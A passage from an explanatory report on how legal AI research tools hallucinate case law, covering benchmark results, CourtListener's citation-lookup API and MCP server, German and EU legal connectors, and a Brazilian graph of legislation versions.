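LexisNexis defended its advertising by pointing to the word "linked". It told Legal Dive that a linked citation is one users can open through a hyperlink. If a citation has no link, the company could not validate it against its own data. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), LexisNexis said it promised "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

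On this reading, the promise is only that the source exists, not that it supports the answer. Magesh and colleagues point out that a product could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, and still meet this standard.

In one example from the Stanford test, Lexis+ AI stated that Missouri law makes unauthorized camping on state-owned land a misdemeanor, and cited *Byrd v. State*, 679 S.W.3d 492. The case is real and discusses that law, but the answer did not mention that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in *Byrd*. A lawyer who only checked that the link worked would have found nothing wrong, and one who skimmed the opinion's description of the law might have thought it confirmed the answer.

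Dahn (2024) argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer does little harm, because researchers notice it when they read the source. He considers entirely wrong answers more dangerous, since reading the cited sources does not always reveal the error. He accepts that users would still have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors.

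His argument depends on lawyers reading the sources. The lawyers in *Mata* and *Farris* did not read them properly, and more reliable products may make such neglect more tempting. Magesh and colleagues note that lawyers who verify each claim by hand lose some of the efficiency the products are supposed to provide.

### Tests since 2024

The tested products are now old. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, after the researchers had finished testing the first. It released its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel in August 2025. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the Stanford test covers neither Protégé nor the new CoCounsel.

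The closest later test is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 questions to three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to lawyers working without generative AI. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. At least two evaluators graded each response without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and suitability for a client 10%.

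The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on average for their sources. Products with their own legal databases therefore seem to find better authorities, even when their answers are no more accurate.

These scores cannot be compared with the Stanford hallucination rates. Evaluators gave partial credit, so an accuracy of 80% does not mean one answer in five contained an error. The questions also specified which jurisdiction to search, which removed one reason a product might cite inapplicable authority. When ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law, it sometimes answered from memory and still earned points, whereas a system restricted to fetched sources would have had to decline.

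The largest companies are missing from the results. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Lexis+ AI had earlier withdrawn from every part of the first Vals study except legal research, and the legal research report has no score for it. The withdrawal policy probably makes the published results look better than the market as a whole, since vendors have more reason to withdraw after a poor score. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

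*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, instead measured the work people produce with AI tools. Law students were given six legal tasks and used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources; OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model; or no AI. Law professors graded accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*. The published trial had 137 students, according to *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* by Clio, which now sells Vincent.

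Vincent and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the work. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% across five tasks. Work done with Vincent contained hallucinations about as often as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. Vincent's result is encouraging for retrieval, but the students could correct a tool's mistakes before handing in their work. The trial took place in October and November 2024, so it too tested older products.

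No independent test comparable to the Stanford one has turned up for the current CoCounsel or Protégé. Vaquill AI's *Lexis AI vs Westlaw AI*, a comparison by a competitor, also found no independent retest commissioned by either company. Legal experts would have to grade the answers by hand, which is expensive, and outsiders need the companies' permission to use the products. The current products may be much better than those of 2024, but there is no such public measurement of how often they still misstate the law or cite a source that does not support their answers.

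## CourtListener: looking up United States cases by citation

Anyone can use CourtListener, Free Law Project's free database of court decisions, whereas outsiders need a company's permission to test Westlaw or Lexis. CourtListener holds more than nine million decisions from over 2,000 courts, according to Free Law Project (2026). In April 2024, Free Law Project added a service that looks up the case citations in a text. In May 2026, it launched an MCP server, a program that gives AI agents tools for searching the database, retrieving decisions and checking citations.

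Lissner's *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* presented the lookup service as a response to cases like *Mata*, in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether its own citations were real. The service checks citations against a collection of decisions instead of using a language model, so it gives an independent answer.

### From text to matched case

Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* documents four steps:

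1. A program sends the service a text of up to 64,000 characters, which is about 50 pages.
2. Eyecite, an open-source tool that Free Law Project developed with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, finds each case citation and records where it starts and ends.
3. Eyecite converts misspelled or unusual reporter abbreviations to the standard form. To compile the list of abbreviations, its developers analyzed more than 50 million citations from over two centuries of case law.
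4. The service looks for each combination of volume, reporter and page among about 18.1 million citations, and returns a status code along with any decision it finds.

Lissner's example is a sentence about same-sex marriage that begins "Obergefell v. Hodges (576 US 644)". Eyecite finds "576 US 644" and gives its position as 22 to 32, because 22 characters come before it and it is 10 characters long. A program can use the position to turn the citation into a link. Eyecite then adds the missing periods to make "576 U.S. 644", and the service returns the case's record with the status code 200.

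Free Law Project calls this record a cluster because it links all the opinions judges wrote in one case, such as the majority opinion and the dissents. The cluster also lists parallel citations, which refer to the same decision in other publishers' books.

The status codes follow the convention of web servers, which return 404 when a page is missing.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The citation matches a decision | 576 U.S. 644 |
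| 300 | The citation matches more than one decision | 1 H. 150 |
| 400 | The text looks like a citation, but no such reporter is known | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 404 | The citation has a valid form, but the database has no match | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 429 | The service did not look the citation up, because the request contained too many | The 251st citation in a text |

The "H." in "1 H. 150" can stand for Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports. Two of the three have a case at that volume and page, so CourtListener returns both *Louis v. Steamboat Buckeye* and *Fell v. Parke*, and the caller has to choose. Two decisions can also share a citation because they start on the same printed page. The European Union avoids this problem by giving each of its acts a unique CELEX number.

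A program should also check for code 429, which marks every citation after the 250th as unchecked. If it looks only for 404s, it will treat those citations as valid. It should resend the text from the first citation marked 429.

The service ignores statutes and law journal articles. It also ignores "id." and "supra", which lawyers use to refer back to a source they have already cited. If a brief cites a case in full once and then relies on it ten more times as "id. at 751", the service checks only the full citation.

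### When a real number carries the wrong name

Suppose a model invents a shipping case and writes "Dunmore v. Halloran, 576 U.S. 644 (2015)". The service returns code 200 because 576 U.S. 644 exists. The match does not depend on the case name, and a caller can also send just the volume, reporter and page. To catch the error, the caller must compare the case name in the text with the returned record.

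| | In the brief | In the returned record |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 576 U.S. 644 | 576 U.S. 644 |
| Year | 2015 | 2015 |
| Case name | Dunmore v. Halloran | Obergefell v. Hodges |

The year happens to match, so the problem shows only in the case name. The start position helps locate that name, which usually comes just before it.

Comparing names is harder than comparing numbers. An exact comparison would wrongly flag "Cmty. for Creative Nonviolence v. Reid" if the record spells out the first word. A loose comparison could accept an invented "United States v. Carter" whose number belongs to *United States v. Washington*, because half the name matches. A sensible program would expand abbreviations, ignore common parties such as "United States", and show doubtful matches to a person.

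### Why a lookup can miss a real case

A 404 does not prove that a case is invented, because CourtListener has gaps. *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* (Palin, 2026) explains how they arise. About 200 programs download new decisions from court websites soon after their release. Most decisions have no volume or page number at that point, because no publisher has printed them yet. About 20 states solve this by assigning each decision a number themselves, called a neutral citation. For the rest, Free Law Project has to obtain the printed books and scan them.

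Harvard's law library had scanned the older books, but its collection ends in 2018, so CourtListener can have the full text of a later decision but not the citation lawyers use for it. A lookup by citation then fails, while a search for the parties' names may succeed. Free Law Project had scanned more than 200,000 pages by April 2026 and aimed to reach 2.5 million by the fall.

Liu and colleagues found 132 correct citations in their test data that the lookup could not match, and some models mistook many of them for fabrications. It is safer to label such a citation "unverified" and look for the case elsewhere.

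### The tools for agents

The MCP server became available on May 12, 2026, first in Anthropic's Claude. Free Law Project now also lists it for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Enterprise. Users sign in with a free CourtListener account.

The server offers keyword search and a newer semantic search. Free Law Project opened semantic search to outside programs in November 2025, after computing embeddings for all its case law (Gao, 2025, *Semantic Search API Now Live!*). It added semantic search to the website in May 2026 and kept keyword search as the default (Free Law Project, 2026).

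These are the tools that matter most for citations:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| search | Searches decisions, court files, judges and oral arguments |
| get_endpoint_item | Returns one record by its CourtListener ID |
| read_document | Returns the text of an opinion, whole or in parts |
| search_document | Finds exact words in up to ten documents at a time |
| extract_citations | Finds all citations in a text, including statutes, "id." and "supra" |
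| analyze_citations | Looks up each case citation and compares the case names |

The descriptions of the two document tools come from *CourtListener*, a listing by Gumloop, which hosts connections of this kind. Anthropic's entry in Claude's directory, also titled *CourtListener*, includes neither tool, so some agents may have to get the text through get_endpoint_item.

According to Gumloop, analyze_citations warns when a number matches but the name in the text "differs significantly" from the one in the database. The agent itself therefore does not have to compare the names in the *Dunmore* example. The listing does not define a significant difference, so a developer would have to test how the tool handles partly correct names.

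The fetch tools take CourtListener's own ID numbers, such as 2812209 for the opinion in *Obergefell*, rather than reporter citations. An agent that starts from "576 U.S. 644" must first look up the citation, then find the opinion's ID in the cluster and fetch the text. Each step is exact, but a reviewer needs the log to connect the citation in the answer with the text the agent read.

### One question through the tools

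Suppose a company asks whether a court has to accept a federal agency's reading of an unclear federal law. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, 467 U.S. 837 (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

An agent might work on the question like this:

1. It calls search in semantic mode, limits the results to the Supreme Court, and receives a list of decisions with their IDs. *Chevron* ranks first because its wording is close to the question.
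2. It fetches *Chevron* by its ID and reads the opinion.
3. It drafts an answer with a quotation, and search_document finds the quoted words in the opinion.
4. It passes the draft to analyze_citations, which matches both the number and the name.
5. It tells the company that courts must accept any reasonable interpretation.

The answer is wrong even though every tool worked correctly. A keyword search for "Chevron" and "overruled", limited to cases after 2020, would probably have found *Loper Bright*, but the agent would have had to generate that query itself.

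A less careful agent could also skip steps 2 to 4 and cite *Chevron* from the search results or from memory. The server does not prevent this. The Model Context Protocol specification (2024) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model decides when to call them. Free Law Project's help page does not require an agent to fetch a decision before citing it. One of the page's sample prompts asks the AI to verify every citation in a brief, so the user is expected to request the check.

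The server could not enforce such a rule, because it receives the agent's tool calls but not its answer. Only the application that runs the agent has both, so a developer would have to enforce the rule there, by comparing the cases in the draft answer with the IDs of the opinions the agent fetched.

Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist who writes LawSites, tried the CourtListener connection in Claude before its launch. When he asked for the status of the copyright dispute between Thomson Reuters and ROSS Intelligence, Claude gave him an overview that drew partly on CourtListener and partly on other websites. He then asked for the five latest entries in the court's file, and Claude took them from CourtListener. The second request was for a specific record, which probably left less room for other sources.

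Usage limits also discourage thorough checking. A free account allows 5 requests per minute, 50 per hour and 125 per day, according to Vaquill AI's *CourtListener MCP Server*. At that rate an agent needs at least four minutes to fetch 20 cases, not counting searches. Paid memberships allow up to 1,400 requests a day for $100 a month.

### Whether the case is still good law

A match shows only that the case exists, not whether it supports the claim or is still good law. Vaquill AI points out that CourtListener still matches 410 U.S. 113 to *Roe v. Wade*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Vaquill AI also reports that analyze_citations labels citations "good", "bad" or "ambiguous", and warns that "good" means only that the citation matched.

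Lawyers use a citator to check how later decisions have treated a case. The best-known commercial citators in the United States are Shepard's (LexisNexis) and KeyCite (Thomson Reuters). Bloomberg Law has one called BCite. Gao (2025) explains in *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* that the large publishers pay many lawyers to read new decisions and record what each one does to earlier cases, which makes citators expensive.

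CourtListener lists which opinions cite which, but a citator also needs to show how later opinions treat a case. Free Law Project's *Legal Citation APIs* gives the example of *Obergefell*, for which the database returns 403 citing opinions and the number of times each one cites it. One cites it four times, which may mean that the case was important to the later court, but the count does not show whether that court followed, distinguished or criticized it. Fetching and reading all 403 opinions would take an agent more than three days on a free account. The list can also be incomplete, because CourtListener does not have every parallel citation.

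A citator has to classify each later mention of a decision. *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025) describes the scheme that Free Law Project chose for its own citator, which sorts negative treatments by severity and by whether the two decisions belong to the same chain of appeals. The Supreme Court's decision in *Reid* belongs to the same chain as the appeals court's earlier decision in that dispute, but it is a later decision in a different case from *Aldon*. A citator needs both kinds of link because a higher court can reverse a decision on appeal or reject its reasoning years later in another case.

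In early 2025 Free Law Project tested whether language models could do the simplest part of this work, recognizing when one Supreme Court decision overrules another. The test used about 1,000 decisions: 149 from an official list of overruled cases, and the rest chosen at random from those the Court had not overruled. Eyecite located each mention of the earlier case. The model received that passage with six sentences on either side, and was told whether it came from the main opinion, a concurrence or a dissent. The type of opinion matters because a dissenting judge may write that the majority has overruled a case when the majority denies it.

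Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model with recall above 90%, the share of overruled cases it found. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of its warnings that were right), was above 80%. Only Mistral Large had precision above 80%. These figures imply that between a fifth and a third of Claude's warnings were false alarms. Current models would probably do better, but the task was easier than a citator's usual work because it left out lower courts and decisions that weaken a case without overruling it.

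People disagree about the harder cases too. Free Law Project recruited 30 experienced volunteers, including law librarians, practicing lawyers and court clerks, to build a set of correct answers for testing its citator. At least two people review each citation, and a third resolves any disagreement. The project still needed an "Ambiguous" category for citations its experts could not agree on. By September 2025 the volunteers had settled close to 4,000 citations from nearly 100 Supreme Court cases.

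Commercial citators may also disagree with one another. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* reports significant differences between the established products, but Filevine sells a competing citator, so it has an interest in the result.

An agent has to interpret even a correct warning. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court rejected *Chevron*'s general rule but wrote that it was not calling into question earlier cases decided under that rule. *Chevron*'s own conclusion about the Clean Air Act is still precedent. An agent that dropped every case with a warning would therefore lose some valid authority, though ignoring the warnings would give the company the wrong answer.

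O'Diah says Free Law Project plans to connect its own citator to the MCP server, but Vaquill AI still described it as unfinished in October 2026. Until it is ready, an agent that relies on CourtListener needs another source to check whether a case is still good law, or a person has to check.

### Thomson Reuters's connector

Thomson Reuters launched a connector for Claude on the same day as Free Law Project, but the Thomson Reuters connector does not give Claude separate search and fetch tools. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal* describes the first version, in which Claude sends a legal question to CoCounsel and later collects a finished report with links to Westlaw. A short report takes several minutes and a long one takes 20 minutes or more. Users who want a particular document have to search for it on Westlaw.

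By August 2026, a later version of Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal* sent all legal work through one tool, "Ask CoCounsel", so that CoCounsel made the legal decisions "rather than being second-guessed by the host" (here, Claude).

CoCounsel's advantage is its access to a citator, KeyCite. Thomson Reuters (2026) states that the product draws on 1.4 billion KeyCite signals about whether authorities are still valid, and that users can trace every source with one click. A question about agency interpretations should therefore be less likely to produce an answer based on *Chevron*. But the announcement gives no error rates, and the company's earlier Westlaw product repeated rules from overruled cases in the Stanford test even though it also had KeyCite.

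The disadvantage is that Claude cannot see how CoCounsel searches or chooses its sources. An application built on Claude can log the question and the report, but it cannot require CoCounsel to fetch a decision before citing it. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription who doubts a citation can follow the link and read the decision.

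## Open Legal Data and EUR-Lex: search first, then retrieve by identifier

Public bodies in Europe have designed legal identifiers for computers, so an agent researching European law depends less on the volume and page numbers that CourtListener looks up. It still has to find the right identifier from a user's question or a lawyer's shorthand such as "95/46/EC". Connectors for German and EU law do this in different ways, and almost everything known about how well they work comes from their developers' own descriptions.

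### CELEX, ELI and ECLI

EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal website, gives most of its documents a CELEX number, which is the same in every language. Legislation can also have a European Legislation Identifier (ELI), written as a web address, and judgments can have a European Case Law Identifier (ECLI). The examples below are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and *Google Spain*, a 2014 judgment on people's right to have links about them removed from search results.

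| Identifier | Example | Parts | Who assigns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CELEX | 32016R0679 | 3 (legislation), 2016 (year), R (regulation), 0679 (number) | The EU Publications Office, which runs EUR-Lex |
| ELI | eli/reg/2016/679/oj (after the domain name) | reg (regulation), 2016 (year), 679 (number), oj (text as printed in the Official Journal) | The Publications Office for EU acts, national official journals for national laws |
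| ECLI | ECLI:EU:C:2014:317 | EU (country code), C (Court of Justice), 2014 (year of the decision), 317 (serial number) | The courts, following rules set by a coordinator in each country |

Countries decide for themselves whether to use the last two, according to EUR-Lex's *ELI* and the European e-Justice Portal's *European Case Law Identifier (ECLI)*.

The first digit of a CELEX number shows what kind of document it refers to. The EU's Water Framework Directive, as first adopted, is 32000L0060. Replacing the 3 with a 0 gives the number for its consolidated versions, which include later amendments, and replacing it with a 7 gives the number for the national laws that implement it. An agent that retrieves the document whose number begins with 3 may therefore quote real wording that an amendment has since replaced.

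The year in a judgment's CELEX number is another source of error. According to EUR-Lex, it is the year the case reached the court, whereas an ECLI contains the year of the decision. *Google Spain* is case C-131/12, so its CELEX number is 62012CJ0131. A model that combines the case number with the year of the judgment, 2014, gets 62014CJ0131, which belongs to a different case, C-131/14. The lookup succeeds, and only comparing the case names reveals the error.

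An ELI can match more than one text. EUR-Lex's *EU Publications Office* gives the example of two 2009 decisions that share the number 912, so the plain ELI returns a list. An ELI can also name a single article or paragraph, but in October 2025 such an address still returned the whole act, and an agent had to find the passage within it.

German courts build the last part of an ECLI according to their own rules. The European e-Justice Portal gives the example of an order that the Federal Court of Justice issued on March 15, 2016 under file number 2 StR 487/15. Its identifier is ECLI:DE:BGH:2016:150316B2STR487.15.2. The part after the last colon contains the date, B for *Beschluss* (order), the file number and a final 2, which marks the third order with the same date and file number. German lawyers usually cite the file number, which can therefore fit several decisions. The Federal Constitutional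 Court writes the date in reverse, with the year first. It is safer for an agent to copy an ECLI from a search result than to assemble one.

### The Open Legal Data server

The nonprofit initiative behind Open Legal Data's *OLDP*, a free platform for German court decisions and laws, also runs an MCP server. The platform holds about 424,000 decisions from roughly 1,100 courts, according to the description of another German connector on Glama, a directory of MCP servers.

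Open Legal Data's *OLDP MCP Server* includes a "Search → Retrieve pattern" among its design principles. Search tools return only snippets, and separate tools return the text. Another principle is "Verbatim text only", so the server does not return AI-written summaries that an agent could mistake for the source.

| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| search_cases, search_laws | Snippets from matching decisions or sections |
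| get_case | The text of one decision |
| get_law_section | The text of one section, from the law's abbreviation and the section number |
| validate_citation | Whether a file number, ECLI or section is in the database |
| get_case_references | The laws and decisions that a decision cites |
| get_citing_cases, get_cases_for_law | The decisions that cite a given decision or section |

The documentation works through the request "Find BGH decisions from 2023 about § 823 BGB". The BGH is the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases. § 823 of the Civil Code (BGB) makes people liable for wrongfully injuring someone's health, property or certain other rights.

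1. The agent calls search_cases with the words "§ 823 BGB", the court code BGH, and the first and last days of 2023. It receives a list of decisions with snippets.
2. It calls get_case with the ID of one decision (12345 in the example) and receives the text.
3. It calls get_case_references with the same ID and receives a list of the laws and decisions cited there.

The agent has now read one decision, but it has not retrieved § 823 itself. If it quotes the section, the words come from its memory or from the court's account. It should also call get_law_section with "BGB" and "823", and get_case for any decision from the list in step 3 that it will cite.

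The search in step 1 can also return irrelevant decisions. According to Open Legal Data's *Search*, a decision must contain all the search terms, but they need to be next to each other only if the query puts them in quotation marks. A decision about another section of the BGB could therefore match because the number 823 appears somewhere else in it. The agent can avoid these accidental matches by filtering for decisions that cite § 823 BGB. However, the filter relies on links that a program extracted from the decisions, so it misses any decision in which the program overlooked the citation.

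Open Legal Data describes validate_citation as a "hallucination guard". In its example, the agent checks whether "VI ZR 123/22" is a valid BGH file number. As with CourtListener's lookup, a match proves only that the decision exists, and the lack of a match may only mean that the collection is incomplete. Another German connector, listed on Socket, describes its own validate_citation tool as a "zero-hallucination check", but it searches only 5,000 federal court decisions and would miss many real ones.

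### Errors, cut texts and missing links

Open Legal Data's get_citing_cases and get_cases_for_law tools return an error when the search engine behind them is unavailable, so an agent can tell a failed search from one that found nothing. If they returned an empty list instead, it could lead the agent to report that no later court had discussed a decision when it had not been able to check.

Each error has a "retryable" field. If it is true, the search took too long, and the agent should wait and send the same request again. If it is false, the search engine is down and an immediate retry will not help. The agent can continue with other tools, but it should tell the user that it could not check later decisions. Software can read this field without interpreting the error message, so a developer could block an answer until the check has run.

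Open Legal Data's search ignores dates it cannot read and returns no error. If the agent writes the end date in the German style, 31.12.2023, instead of 2023-12-31, the results can include decisions from 2024 or later. The agent may then present a newer decision as one from 2023 unless it checks the date in the record. Misspelled abbreviations do produce an error. For "DSGVOO", the error message suggests "DSGVO", the German abbreviation for the GDPR.

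A connector to the German government's test portal for legal information handles failed retrieval worse. According to its source code on Glama, when the portal refuses to supply a document, the agent receives ordinary text instead of a marked error. The text claims that the search results "already contain the most relevant content", which encourages the agent to answer from snippets. The connector can also retrieve a law by its abbreviation, but an agent cannot treat this as exact retrieval, because the developer warns that a request for the German constitution, which the test database lacks, "will fail or return wrong law".

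The same connector rewrites some searches. If an agent searches for *Revision* (an appeal limited to points of law), the connector looks for *Rechtsmittel* (legal remedies) and *Berufung* (an appeal that can reopen the facts). It tries *Revision* only if those searches find nothing.

Truncation can mislead an agent even when retrieval works. To save space in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, Open Legal Data's get_case cuts a decision off after 30,000 characters, or roughly 4,000 German words, unless the agent requests a higher limit of up to 100,000. But in a typical civil judgment, the Federal Court of Justice gives the outcome first, then the facts, then the lower court's reasoning, and only then its own. An agent that reads only the beginning of a long judgment could mistake the lower court's view for the final one. A quotation check would not catch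 this mistake, and it could reject an accurate quotation from the missing part.

Legal Data Hunter, a connector that covers more than 230 jurisdictions, cuts texts much earlier. According to the developer's tool descriptions, reproduced in Gumloop's *Legal Data Hunter*, get_document by default returns only the first 2 KB of a document, about 2,000 characters, with a field that marks the text as truncated. According to an earlier description in Glama's *Legal Data Hunter*, the tool returned the complete text. If an application written for the earlier version counts every get_document call as a fetch, it will now let an agent cite a judgment after reading only its opening lines. The application should also check whether the text is complete.

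Developers separate search from retrieval partly to save space in the model's context. Lawbster's *Tool reference*, which documents a connector to German and EU law, calls the separation "a deliberate design choice" because short search results let the model run many searches in one session. Saving space can conflict with verification, which sometimes requires the agent to read a long judgment to the end.

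Open Legal Data also warns that its cross-references may be incomplete because a program extracts them. If a later decision rejects an earlier one and the program misses the citation, get_citing_cases omits the later decision without returning an error, and the agent may rely on the earlier decision unaware of the conflict.

The links also don't distinguish between versions of a law. Open Legal Data links a decision to a section number, and legislatures sometimes reuse numbers. Until Germany reformed its tenancy law in 2001, § 558 BGB set a time limit for certain claims between landlords and tenants. It now governs rent increases. An agent that requests decisions on § 558 could receive decisions on both subjects, so it should check the date and subject of each one.

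### Turning a loose reference into an identifier

Lawyers usually write references like "art. 6 code civil" rather than database identifiers. Legal Data Hunter's resolve_reference tool looks for the document that matches such a reference. According to its developer, the tool returns nothing if it cannot narrow the reference down to one document.

According to the developer, the tool resolves about 65% of references when the agent names the country and about 31% when it does not. These rates appear to include every case where the tool returns a document, which may not always be the right one.

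The developer gives "Supreme Court of Cassation, 599/19" as one example of an ambiguous reference. Italy and Bulgaria both have a court with that name. If the agent specifies the wrong country and the database contains one decision with that number from that country, the tool returns it as the only match. The exact fetch that follows then retrieves the wrong decision. Someone has to compare the retrieved decision with the original reference to find the error, so the log should contain both.

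*@cyanheads/eur-lex-mcp-server* describes a narrower tool for EU documents, eurlex_lookup_celex. It accepts formal identifiers and complete citations, and does not fill in missing details.

| Reference | Result |
|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2016/679 | The record for the GDPR |
| Directive 95/46/EC | The record for the 1995 data protection directive |
| 95/46/EC | No lookup, because the type of act is missing |
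| Regulation No 17 | No lookup, because the year is missing |
| C-131/12 | No match, with advice to use the case search |
| A page of the Official Journal on which several acts begin | No match, with the CELEX number of each act |

One case number can cover a judgment, court orders and an advisory opinion, so the tool does not resolve C-131/12 and leaves the choice to the agent. The agent also has to supply any missing details, which it may do from memory. Most models can probably identify 95/46/EC as a directive, but the agent may guess the type of an obscure act, and the tool cannot distinguish a guess from something the user wrote.

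Suppose a user asks whether "95/46/EC" lets people have their personal data erased. The agent adds the word "Directive" and gets the CELEX number 31995L0046. It then fetches the document's record, which lists the directive as no longer in force and the GDPR as the act that repealed it. The agent next requests only Article 17 of the GDPR, on the right to erasure. Reading all 88 pages of the GDPR would take several calls, because the connector returns at most 100,000 characters at a time. The record helps the agent check whether the directive is still good law as well as whether it exists, but the connector can report only the repeals that the Publications Office has recorded.

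The connector's search is weaker than its retrieval because keywords match only English titles and document numbers, not the text of the acts. A search for "right to erasure" would miss the GDPR, whose title does not contain those words. The agent could look for a suitable term in the EU's subject thesaurus, but in practice a model may recall the GDPR from its training and look it up directly. That works for famous acts, but exact retrieval cannot help a model find an act it never learned about.

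cyanheads also reports defects in the returned text. Some older documents lack their tables, and the connector counts the gaps. An agent that ignores this count might conclude that a regulation sets no limit when the limit was in a missing table. If a document is not available in the requested language, the connector returns the English version and reports the change. The agent should then make clear that any German quotation is its own translation.

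Other developers rely more on the language model to resolve references. Glama's *Parse OSCOLA Citations* describes a tool for UK law that accepts a citation when its confidence score is at least 0.7 and can use a language model to resolve ambiguous ones. klein-business' *resolve_citation*, for German statutes, requires the agent to split a reference such as "§ 242 BGB" into its parts before calling the tool, so the model does all the interpretation. In both designs, a mistake by the model can lead the agent to fetch the wrong document.

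An agent may also invent a citation after an empty result. The UK project's instructions, reproduced by PolicyLayer, warn that agents most often fabricate citations by formatting details they supposedly know, such as a year and a court, without first resolving the reference. If the lookup fails, the agent should tell the user and ask for better details. The Swedish legal website lagen.nu makes such failures easier to interpret by separately listing the citations it recognizes but has no documents for.

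We found no independent test of how often these tools choose the right document. Glama's average rating of 4.1 out of 5 for Legal Data Hunter's tools measures how clearly the developer described them, not whether they work. On the connector's page in Claude's directory, *Legal Data Hunter*, Anthropic warns that it cannot verify that such tools "will work as intended" or that they won't change. A proper test would give the tools references that lawyers had already matched to documents, and would count wrong matches separately from empty results because wrong matches are harder for users to notice.

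## The SAT-Graph interface: Brazilian legislation as it stood on a given date

A provision can keep its number while its text changes, as § 558 of the German Civil Code did in 2001, so an agent that fetches by number alone may get the wrong text. Hudson de Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, designed a system in which the agent also supplies a date and gets the text in force on that day. Its structure-aware temporal graph, SAT-Graph, stores each provision, its versions and the official acts that changed it. An agent can read the graph through a fixed set of operations called the SAT-Graph API. The paper specifying the API contains worked examples but no measurements, so most of the evidence on whether such a system is worth building comes from other people's experiments.

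### Three faults in similarity search

In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim argues that searching legal texts by similarity of meaning fails in three ways, and gives a Brazilian example of each.

One fault is lost structure, which de Martim calls "mereological blindness" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). If a user asks whether Brazil exempts religious organizations from taxes, a search may return only item VI(b) of Article 150 of the Constitution, which names religious entities, temples and their charities. The fragment has no verb. The article's opening text, called the *caput*, identifies the public bodies that the article restricts, and item VI forbids them to tax the groups listed below it. Without those lines, a model has to guess whether the law exempts these groups or taxes them. Retrieving longer passages would solve this case, but could still miss a definition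 or an exception in a different article. A search that returns only the ten best matches may also leave out some items of a long list.

Similarity search also confuses versions of a law from different dates ("diachronic blindness"). Article 6 of the Constitution lists social rights. Amendments added housing in 2000, food in 2010, transportation in 2015 and a basic-income provision in 2021. If a user asks whether the Constitution included a right to housing in 1999, the answer is no, but a model that receives today's text will probably answer yes. Adding the old versions to the collection is not enough, because the versions share most of their words. Their embeddings are therefore close together, and the search can't reliably rank the 1999 text first. Amending laws also typically state only the new wording, so someone has to reconstruct the full text for a given day by applying each change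 in turn.

The last fault is missing provenance ("causal opacity"), which occurs when a system returns a rule without the official acts that gave it its present force. Article 5, item LVII, on the presumption of innocence, has had the same text since 1988. In 1991 Brazil's Supreme Court allowed the state to imprison people once an appeals court had upheld their conviction. In 2009 the court required a final judgment first, then dropped that requirement in 2016 and restored it in 2019. In 2024 it allowed immediate imprisonment after jury verdicts, based on a different clause. An agent that fetches item LVII gets accurate, current text but cannot tell from it which of these rules applies.

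Developers can reduce the first two faults while keeping similarity search, for instance by attaching the *caput* to every item or filtering the results by date. De Martim accepts that these measures help but considers them partial, because the search still ranks by relevance, which does not establish that a rule was in force.

### Probability Isolation

Language models make unpredictable errors. Under the principle of Probability Isolation, de Martim confines these errors to planning, finding a starting point and writing the answer, rather than trying to eliminate them. Every step between finding the starting point and writing the answer uses identifiers.

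| Stage | What happens | Typical error | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The model turns the question into a series of calls | It leaves out a step or asks about the wrong law | Read the list of calls |
| Finding a starting point | A search matches words such as "Article 6" to possible provisions | The agent picks the wrong provision | Read the ranked candidates and their scores |
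| Retrieval by identifier | The API returns versions, texts and amending acts | The graph contains a mistake | Compare the result with an official source |
| Writing | The model turns the results into prose | It overstates what the text provides | Compare the answer with the retrieved text |

The API rejects some planning errors before anything runs, such as an invalid date or a call to a nonexistent operation. By contrast, Open Legal Data's search silently ignores dates it cannot parse.

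If a user asks a question that doesn't name a provision, such as when workers may strike, the agent can search the text of the law by meaning, but it should treat the results only as leads. Before using a passage as evidence, it retrieves the version the passage belongs to, checks the dates and looks up the surrounding provisions.

That last step deals with lost structure. For item VI(b) of Article 150, getItemAncestors returns everything above it in the hierarchy, including item VI and the *caput*. A related operation does the same for a particular date. The agent follows recorded links, so it finds the governing text however far away it is on the page.

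### How the graph stores a law

The data model uses librarians' distinction between a work and its successive texts. Article 6 remains the same article even though its wording has changed several times, so the graph stores the article and its wordings separately.

| Object | What it represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
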